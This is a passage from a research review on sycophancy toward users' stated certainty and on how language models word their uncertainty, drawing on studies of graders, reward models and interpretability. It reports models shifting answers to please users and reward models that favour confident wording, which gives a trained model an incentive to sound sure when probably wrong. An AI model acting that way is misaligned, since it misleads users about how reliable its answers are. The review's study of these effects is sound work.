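| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

On the debate questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes 2.7 times as often after "It might be the case" as after "It might not be the case". With "certainly" instead of "might", the ratio was 15.

Bhalla and Gligorić conclude that sycophancy increases with commitment. For plain statements, the models agreed more with a user who said "probably" than with one who said "maybe", but they didn't reliably agree even more with a user who was certain. Across all three sources, going from the weakest wording to "probably" raised the score in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and source. Going from "probably" to certainty raised it in ten and lowered it in eight.

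Some of the more extreme scores are hard to interpret. The highest, 5.97 for Mistral when choosing between two answers, is so large because of the constant τ. It implies that Mistral chose the suggested answer about 93% of the time after the positive sentence and never after the negative one. With τ = 0.01, the same choices would score about 1.97. At the low end, Claude Haiku scored −0.97 when the added sentence was "Isn't it certainly the case?" A model could answer "no" because the claim isn't certain, even if it assigns the claim a high probability.

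The paper also describes commands ("Consider that…") as the only form in which the score rises at every step in every model, but its full results contain several exceptions. The weakest commands, unlike the others, end in "will you?"

Newer models differ widely in how far they follow the user's stated belief. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, using over 11,000 prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced. Two other language models estimated the probability that each prompt and each response expressed for the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the response's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), on the prompt's.

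Among current flagship models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score in ordinary conversation, close to 0, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the highest, 28. At a score of 28, a model that expresses 50% confidence to a neutral user would express about 65% to a user who sounds 90% sure.

All the models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted than when the user discussed it. The flagships then ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 reached 19. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth of the claim mattered, so following the instruction wasn't harmless. The scores also depend on the prompts, since in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on those written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. A single slope also combines which side the user takes with how strongly they take it, so it can't show whether "certain"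 moves a model more than "probably".

### How much movement is reasonable

A user's opinion is evidence if people are more likely to hold it when it is true. So Bhalla and Gligorić are too strict when they argue that their added sentences contain no evidence and that a model that shifts is therefore responding to social pressure.

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the museum is open on Mondays at 60%. Suppose also that users say "I think it's open" in 80% of cases where it is open and 40% where it is closed. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to

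(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

If users say "I'm certain it's open" in 30% of cases where it is open and 5% of cases where it is closed, the same calculation gives a 0.90 probability that it is open. An assistant should then adjust its estimate more when a user sounds surer. The right size of the adjustment depends on how much more often users sound certain when they are right than when they are wrong, which the SWAY experiment didn't measure.

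Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used a control to separate this kind of updating from sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending a certain way or people in a given country accepting some behaviour. They asked again after adding that a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and then a third time with the belief attributed to the user ("I believe"). An opinion should count for about the same whoever holds it, so a larger shift towards the user's opinion than towards the third person's suggests sycophancy.

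The table gives the shifts in log-odds. A shift of 0.62 would take a model from 50% to 65%.

| Model | Shift toward a third person's view | Further shift when it is the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

GPT-4o-mini moved toward the opinion mostly regardless of whose it was. The two small Llama models moved toward the user's opinion but not the third person's. A test that compared only "no opinion" with "user's opinion" would have made GPT-4o-mini look fairly sycophantic, even though most of its shift might be ordinary updating.

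The control isn't perfect. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it, so the first column may already contain some sycophancy. Conversely, a user may know more about their own situation than a stranger does, so a model could reasonably give the user's view extra weight.

They also measured how far each model's probabilities were from those given by Bayes' rule, using the model's own estimates of how likely the outcome and the evidence were. The user's opinion increased this error when the model's probability was already too high and reduced it when the probability was too low. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rose by 0.097 in the first case and fell by 0.104 in the second. But the calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so it treats all movement toward the user as unwarranted. Only the comparison with a third person addresses the possibility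 that the opinion is informative.

A small additional test on Llama 3.2 3B varied the certainty. The total shift rose from 0.48 when the opinion-holder "thinks" the outcome will occur to 1.11 when they are "pretty sure". Of this 0.63 increase, 0.36 also appeared when the opinion belonged to the third person, so more than half of the effect of sounding surer was not specific to the user. The test covered only one small model and one change of phrase, but a larger study would need to make the same comparison.

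### When the model itself is unsure

How far a model should move also depends on how sure it was to begin with. In Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, seven models answered medical, economics and business questions with ten options. The researchers repeated each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculated the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of answers that chose option a. H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly between two options.

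Each model then answered a version with only four options. The researchers suggested a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models switched.

| Questions | Seven models, H = 0 | Seven models, H > 0 | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
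| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |

Models differed greatly in how much their switching depended on their uncertainty. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of those where its answers had all agreed and 77% of those where they hadn't. On three of the four question sets, Olmo 3.1 32B's uncertainty hardly affected how often it switched.

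Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0 "pure sycophancy" and the rest uncertainty-driven conformity. The second label is sound, since models do switch more readily when they are unsure. The first claims too much, because the prompt behind these figures only said "Consider this alternative option" and stated no belief for the model to agree with. A hundred identical answers also don't guarantee that the model was certain, and it might take the follow-up as a sign that its first answer was wrong. The suggestion was always wrong, so a model that never switched would have scored best.

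They also tried "I believe the correct answer is…" and a version that attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more often as the apparent expertise increased. In GPT-5.4, apparent expertise affected how switching rose with the model's uncertainty, but not how often the model switched when it was sure. These prompts change both who is speaking and how sure they sound, and none has the user say "I'm certain", so they don't isolate the effect of certainty.

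### Retrieved documents that hedge

An assistant with web access also reads text by people outside the conversation. If one page says the museum "is closed on Mondays" and another says it "may be open", the assistant should usually give the first page more weight. Direct tests are hard to find, so it is unclear whether current models do this.

The closest studies vary something other than how certain the evidence sounds. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) changes how credible the source is, how detailed the evidence is and how recent it is. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) retrieves web paragraphs that take opposite sides on a question, and measures how convincing a model finds each one by pairing it with at least five from the other side. Researchers could use that design to study hedges, but real paragraphs that differ in certainty also differ in length, relevance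 and content.

There is some evidence that models can drop hedges when they rewrite a text. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) gives an example of news headlines generated from a prompt that contains expressions of uncertainty. One headline uses the words "conclude" and "comprehensive", and another uses "suggests" and "possible". This example concerns what the model writes and provides little evidence about how much it trusts the source.

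Researchers could directly test how hedges affect a model's answers by giving it two documents that disagree, adding a hedge to one, then moving the hedge to the other and counting how often the answer changes. They would also need to decide which answer is right. A careful scientific article may hedge a well-supported result that an advertisement would state as fact, so a model that always trusted hedged claims less would sometimes trust the worse source.

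### Models as graders

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether words of certainty or doubt affect these grades. The researchers took answers that people had already labelled right or wrong and had GPT-4o add a phrase that made each answer sound less or more certain. They then gave the grading model the question, a reference answer and the modified answer, and had it grade the modified answer as correct or incorrect.

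The table gives the percentage of correct answers, originally written by GPT-4, that each grader accepted.

| Grader | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

GPT-4o rejected about one in four correct answers when they contained a hedge. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of them. On correct answers from another chatbot, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by only 6.6 points, so the size of the penalty depends on the answers as well as the grader. Some hedges were very strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a grader could mistake for a refusal.

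Human graders hardly reacted to the markers. Three groups of three people each graded 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for strengthened ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. The task is easy because graders only need to check whether an answer matches the reference. Hedging may still affect which response people like better, and other research finds that they often prefer confident text.

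The models had a stronger bias when choosing between two responses. As the grader, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after hedges were added to GPT-4o's responses. Some of these pairs contained two correct responses, and preferring the unhedged one is not always a mistake. But hedges also lowered accuracy when only one response was correct. Llama 3 8B chose the correct response 77.0% of the time when there were no markers, and 46.8% of the time when only the correct response contained a hedge.

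These graders are old, and an exact repeat of the experiment with newer ones is hard to find, but later work on other tasks had similar results. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven language models score answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale. Hedged answers averaged 2.610, and confident answers with the same content averaged 3.276. The hedged scores are about 20% lower. The abstract incorrectly gives 25.6%, which is close to how much higher the confident scores are. Sounding sure may be a legitimate criterion in an interview, though, so the lower scores are weaker evidence of grader error than the rejection of a correct fact.

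*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, by comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in ranking right answers above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%.

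### What these grades reward

A grader's bias against hedged answers has more effect when developers use its scores to choose or train a model. Software that generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to discard hedged answers in favor of plain ones. If training makes high-scoring answers more likely, the model learns to leave out hedges.

GPT-4o's grades illustrate why. It accepted 92.7% of plain correct answers and 73.7% of hedged ones. It also wrongly accepted 17.9% of plain incorrect answers and 11.4% of hedged ones. For a model that is right with probability c, the chance of acceptance is therefore

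plain: 0.927c + 0.179(1 − c)

hedged: 0.737c + 0.114(1 − c)

At c = 0.6, this is 63% for the plain answer and 49% for the hedged one. At c = 0.2, it is 33% and 24%. The plain answer does better at every value of c, so a model trained on these grades would gain by sounding sure even when it was probably wrong. A grader that ignored hedges would remove this incentive but give the model no reason to hedge.

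Fein and colleagues propose a ranking that does reward honest hedging. From best to worst, the answers are plain and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, and plain and wrong. Suppose these score 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 points. If c is the model's confidence that its answer is correct, its expected score is c for a plain answer and 0.2 + 0.6c for a hedged one, so hedging scores higher on average whenever the model is less than 50% sure.

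To bring reward models closer to this order, the researchers compared activations for hedged and plain answers, found the direction that separates them, and removed it from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in all five reward models. Afterwards, the models preferred plain wording on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where they had not.

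Some developers penalize hedges on purpose, because a model can also use vague wording to avoid losing points. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows more hedges in longer descriptions. Each hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it to 61%. This discourages descriptions that hedge everything, but the penalty only counts phrases, so beyond the allowance "possibly a heron" lowers the reward by the same factor whether the bird is blurred or in focus.

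## How models word their uncertainty and whether the words match

A grader that marks down hedged answers can lead a model to leave doubt out of its text. If a user asks whether the museum in Ghent opens on Mondays but not how sure the assistant is, the user will see that the answer is uncertain only if the model adds words such as "I think so" or "probably".

### How often models hedge unasked

Models from 2023 rarely expressed certainty or doubt unless asked. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine of them, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. With an ordinary prompt, 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking for such expressions raised it to 65%.

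Averaged over all prompts except the ordinary one, 20% of answers contained a booster (wording that expresses certainty) and 14% contained a hedge (wording that expresses doubt). Answers with boosters were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with hedges, so the wording gave some indication of whether an answer was correct. The 47% figure comes from prompts that asked for reasoning or for these markers, so it doesn't describe what ordinary users saw at the time.

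In a more recent preregistered study, *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the person or thing the question was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt asked for accurate, concise answers and didn't mention confidence. Two raters coded the wording of the answers as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or something in between.

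| Model | Asked for clarification or declined, incomplete questions | Error rate, complete | Error rate, incomplete | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
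| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% | 75.3% |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Treating hedging as a yes-or-no signal gives an AUROC of about 0.57 (0.5 plus half the difference between these rates). Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 using all three levels of wording. A user who discarded every hedged answer would lose about 17% of the answers and reduce the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

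The incomplete questions test whether models indicate when they are guessing. If a question asks for a chief's tribe without identifying the chief, a model has to assume which chief is meant before it can name a tribe. Only 27 of the 471 answers that relied on an assumption like this mentioned the assumption or the missing information. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

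The 75.3% figure somewhat overstates how often errors came with no warning, because the middle category includes weak hedges such as "likely" as well as plain statements. The raters also found the categories hard to apply. Their first codings agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they then reread the definitions and recoded the wording.

The study can't show whether the models were unsure when they wrote these answers, because the service that ran them returned no token probabilities and the researchers didn't repeat the questions. If a model was sure of a wrong answer, leaving out the hedge accurately reflected its confidence. Either way, a missing hedge gives users poor evidence that an answer is right.

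Comparable hedging rates for leading commercial models are hard to find. The closest figures measure how well wording separates right from wrong answers in models from 2025 and earlier. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on human ratings to score how confident a sentence sounds. They then compared an ordinary prompt, a prompt that told the model to hedge when unsure, and a prompt that asked for a numerical confidence. The table gives the AUROC on SimpleQA.

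| Model | Wording, ordinary prompt | Wording, told to hedge | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

These scores treat a refusal as zero confidence, so a model can score well by declining questions it would get wrong, even if it never hedges an answer. That may be why GPT-5-mini, with the ordinary prompt, reached 0.76 here but only 0.54 and 0.57 on two easier question sets.

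Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need an explicit prompt to express it in words. This describes Claude Sonnet 4 well, but GPT-5's wording hardly improved when it was told to hedge, even though its stated confidence numbers were informative about its errors. GPT-5's wording became more informative when the model reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, but its numbers were no better than chance. Asking for confidence in one form can therefore miss information that a model gives in another.

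### Scoring faithful wording

In 2024 Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed a score for faithful wording that compares how decisive a sentence sounds with how consistently the model repeats its content. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, give this formula for a response of L sentences:

F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|

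Here dec(s) is the decisiveness of sentence s, which a language model scores from 0 to 1, and conf(s) is the sentence's sampling consistency. To compute conf(s), Liu and Cohan sample 20 more responses and have another model compare each one with the sentence. A response scores 0 if it agrees with the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it does neither. Then conf(s) is 1 minus the average score.

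Suppose the assistant writes, "The museum is probably open on Mondays." Of 20 further responses, 12 agree, 6 say it is closed and 2 don't mention Mondays. Then

conf = 1 − (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.65

The scoring model gives sentences with "probably" an average decisiveness of 0.68, so F = 1 − |0.68 − 0.65| = 0.97. If the assistant had written "The museum is open on Mondays", which has a decisiveness of 1, F would be 0.65.

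A simple average over many questions would give a high score to a model that never hedges if most of the questions were easy. The score for a whole question set therefore weights ten bands of confidence equally, from lowest to highest. If a model always sounds certain, F equals its confidence in each band, so the overall score is 0.5.

Wording unrelated to a model's confidence can score higher than 0.5, the score Liu and Cohan give for such wording. A model that called every answer "about even", with a decisiveness of 0.5, would differ from its confidence by at most 0.5 and by 0.25 on average, so it would score 0.75. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model's words follow its confidence.

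According to Tao and colleagues, Yona and her co-authors found that, regardless of the prompt, models' hedges did not match how consistently the models gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Later researchers have improved the match with other prompts and with training.

### Does "probably" mean the same thing each time?

A model can also score badly because it uses words differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" only when nine in ten of its samples agreed, a reader who knew this could still infer that agreement from the word. Liu and Cohan test for such consistent meanings with what they call marker internal confidence, the average of conf(s) over all sentences in which a model uses a given marker on a given task.

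They computed it for 13 models on 11 question sets, with a prompt that told the models to hedge, and counted "no hedge" as a marker. They then measured how far each sentence's confidence was from its marker's average. For example, if half the sentences with "probably" have a confidence of 0.5 and half have 0.9, the average is 0.7 and the error is 0.2. The error is larger if the average comes from a task on which the model uses the word differently.

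The last two columns of the table show whether the markers keep the same order of confidence from task to task. A rank correlation of 1 means the order never changes, and 0 means the order on one task does not help predict the order on another.

| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Rank correlation, all sentences | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
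| GPT-5-Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Models' uncertainty words are fairly stable within a task. Across tasks, GPT-5's error more than doubles, while the errors of the Gemini 3 models and Qwen3-32B change much less. Liu and Cohan report that larger models in a family consistently have smaller errors, but GPT-5 does no better across tasks than GPT-5-Nano.

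Leaving out the unhedged sentences lowered the rank correlation in 11 of the 13 models. Some decline is expected when a marker with a stable rank is removed, but the large drops in Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B suggest that most of the apparent order in their markers came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For a reader, whether these two models hedge is much more informative than which hedge they choose.

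Qwen3-32B illustrates how the meaning of a word shifts. The table gives the average confidence behind four of its markers on five question sets.

| Marker | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

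The word "possibly" goes with much higher confidence on SciQ, a set of school science questions, than "probably" does on SimpleQA. A hedge should roughly indicate how hard the question was for the model, but readers would already have to know that to interpret either word.

The experiment probably exaggerates this shift, because the prompt required a "hedged answer" even to questions that were easy for the model. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, and GPT-5 wrote "It was likely Brent", although each model's samples all agreed. These hedges may reflect the instruction more than any doubt. This explanation fits the results for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the gap between how decisive a marker sounds and how consistent the samples are was largest for the markers with the highest confidence.

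A marker's average can also change even if the model uses the word the same way. If a model uses "probably" whenever its confidence is between 0.5 and 0.95, the average will be near the top of that range on an easy task and near the bottom on a hard one. Qwen3-32B did keep some distinctions throughout, with "probably" averaging higher than "possibly" on all 11 question sets. Repeating the experiment with the hedge optional would give a better estimate of how inconsistent models are in ordinary use.

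### What "likely" means to people and to models

Using "likely" consistently for the same probability helps only readers who know what that probability is. Other readers interpret the word as they would in a person's writing, and people disagree about what such words mean. In a 1964 essay, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that his colleagues had agreed to call an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but when he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed fixed ranges for such phrases, such as 75%, give or take about 12 points, for "probable".

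Liu and Cohan compare a later survey of readers with scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they use to rate decisiveness. The last column shows the range of the middle half of the readers' answers.

| Phrase | Gemini 2.0 Flash, average | Readers' median | Middle half of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
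| Likely | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Probably | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Probably not | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 |
| Improbable | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05–0.22 |

The model's average is within 0.08 of the readers' median for all 16 phrases compared. Readers differ from one another by more than that. For "we believe", a quarter of them gave 0.65 or less and a quarter gave 0.85 or more.

Models interpret hedges less accurately in freer text. Tao and colleagues had people use a scale from 0 to 100 to rate thousands of hedged sentences written by language models. GPT-5's ratings had a root-mean-square error of 13.5 points against the human average, compared with 7.1 points for a small model the researchers had trained on such ratings.

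Both errors leave out most of the disagreement among people because the researchers discarded ratings far from the average for a sentence's intended level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. They acknowledge that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how nine models choose a phrase for a known probability, which is a different task from interpreting a phrase. Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and the model had to describe the event's likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

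The main score compares forecasts that the model gave different phrases and measures how often the stronger phrase went to the higher probability. The score is reduced if the model never used some of the phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 and always chose the same phrase for the same forecast. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the phrases with ranges set by experts, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, while the errors they report for other models ranged from 24 to 41 points. All nine models tended to overstate how likely the event was, though GPT-5.4 by only about one point.

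The models also described how uncertain each forecast was, choosing from a second list of phrases that ran from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on this task, and no model scored above 0.40. Giving the models the key statistics instead of the 100 estimates didn't help. They mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the forecast.

This low score is partly due to the test. For an event with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from about 1.6 to 7 percentage points. The phrase "completely uncertain" would not fit any of these forecasts, so a sensible speaker would leave some phrases unused and lose points for it. Under one of the paper's two penalties, a model that used two of the seven phrases in perfect order would score only 0.53. When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance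 of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

The results on likelihood suggest that at least one recent model can match "likely" to roughly the probability it conveys when given the number. If the model's hedges about its own answers mislead readers, the cause is more likely to be how it turns its internal confidence into a phrase, because it can already turn a stated number into one. The study didn't test such hedges.

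In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used earlier psychology research to find the confidence values people give to 115 phrases. They then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o's answers on SciQ. For "almost certain", the human value is 0.92 and GPT-4o's is 0.68. The gap is wider for "very likely" (0.85 and 0.36) and "likely" (0.66 and 0.00).

GPT-4o's values are fitted to predict whether an answer is right, so they don't show how the model understands the phrases. The fitting method averages the values of all the phrases in an answer and evaluates that average as a prediction, using the same logarithmic score that Zhu and colleagues used to reward confidence in debates. If every answer contained only one phrase, the best value for a phrase would be the accuracy of the answers that contain it. The method also pulls similar phrases toward the same value.

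A value of 0.00 for "likely" means at most that the word appeared with wrong answers in Duan and colleagues' sample, and it may not mean even that. The values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and all those in the published comparison are multiples of 1/31, which suggests that they are ranks or rescaled scores. They were also fitted on only 300 questions per question set, so rare phrases would appear in very few answers.

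Their other results are less extreme. Scoring answers with the human values predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so the models' phrases overlap in meaning with ordinary human usage. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the human values did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. Fitted values raised this to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model's answers also worked reasonably well on other models, which suggests that the models use the phrases in similar ways.

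### How models represent uncertain wording

The mismatch between words and confidence could arise because a model's wording depends only partly on its uncertainty about the answer. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for evidence of this in the activations of three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

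Researchers prompted models to express uncertainty and had another language model score how unsure each answer sounded. They built a steering direction from the activations at the last token of the questions that got the most and least certain-sounding answers. Adding this direction made a model's answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. A direction built from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets. The activations therefore contain information about how certain an answer will sound before the model writes it.

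Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction controls how models word their uncertainty. Their steering experiments show that changing one direction is enough to change the wording, but other directions might also work. The direction may also mix hedging with abstention, because "I don't know" scores high for sounding unsure. When they used the direction to correct mismatched answers, Llama's average refusal rate rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

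They then compared how unsure the answers sounded against semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. The table shows the correlation between the two, with the share of questions the model refused to answer in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (5.4%) | 0.38 (9.1%) | 0.05 (42.8%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 (1.9%) | 0.24 (6.1%) | 0.15 (15.4%) |

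The lowest correlations probably understate the connection between wording and uncertainty. A model that replies "I don't know" every time it is asked a question sounds very unsure, but its semantic entropy is zero because the replies all mean the same thing. In both models, the correlation is lower on question sets with more refusals, although the sets also differ in other ways.

Refusals can't explain the whole gap. On TriviaQA, where Llama refused few questions, many of its wrong answers had high semantic entropy but confident wording, which means the model confidently gave conflicting answers when sampled repeatedly on the same question.

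Wording also contains some information about errors that semantic entropy misses. Using both to predict Llama's wrong answers on PopQA gave an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for entropy alone. On TriviaQA, adding wording raised the AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.80.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) examines how one small model, Qwen3-4B, produces words such as "might". It uses short stories in which the correct degree of certainty follows from logic. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil is in the blue one. If it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in the blue one.

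Three prompts each gave the model a different way to express uncertainty. In stories that left the question open, it was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

To find the mechanism, the researchers used transcoders, which are networks that break a layer's computation into many features, few of which are active at once. They picked out features that were more active in one kind of story and pushed the next word toward "is" or toward "might". Suppressing the 20 strongest uncertainty features reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%. When the researchers suppressed the 20 strongest certainty features, the model still expressed certainty in 100% of the stories that warranted it.

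Mazzaccara and colleagues infer that the model expresses certainty by default, through many features that are active in both kinds of story, and hedges when a small group of features overrides that default. The difference between the two interventions is better evidence for their account than the loss of hedging, which is unsurprising because they chose the uncertainty features for promoting words like "might". If their account also holds for larger models, an unhedged statement would often mean only that the uncertainty features were too weak to change the wording.

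Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences. But the features can also add unnecessary doubt. In a separate test, they changed "can" to "could" in a statement about someone being able to start a fire with kindling.

The same features affected whether the model abstained but had almost no effect on its numerical score. Strengthening them changed 30 of 82 wrong answers to "I don't know", but lowered only 1 of 241 wrong scores of 5. By then the model gave a score of 5 a probability of about 95%, which left these features little room to change it.

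This could mean that hedging and abstaining share a mechanism in Qwen3-4B that has little effect on its numerical ratings. That would fit the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, whose words and numbers differed so much in how well they predicted errors. But a simpler explanation is possible, because the prompt for the score asked how confident the model was about the answer without having it state one. A 5 could therefore mean that the model was sure the story left the question open.

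## How training discourages or improves the wording of uncertainty

A language model first learns to predict text written by people, who often hedge. Developers then train it further, often on human ratings, and this later training can make it hedge less. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3. The original model and a version trained on example responses both used more hedges than boosters, which are words that express certainty. The version also trained on human ratings used more boosters than hedges. Llama 2 showed a similar shift between its base and chat models, but the chat model was trained on both example responses and human ratings, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

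### Human ratings and reward models

To train on human ratings, developers show people pairs of responses and record which one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Zhou and colleagues looked for hedges in four sets of preference data, including sets from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with boosters (expressions of certainty). Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so the raters preferred text with no marker of either certainty or uncertainty.

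These differences are small, and the texts differed in content as well as wording. The hedged answers may have been worse, and raters may have been rejecting their errors rather than their hedges. In the same paper's tests of nine models, answers with hedges were wrong more often than answers with boosters.

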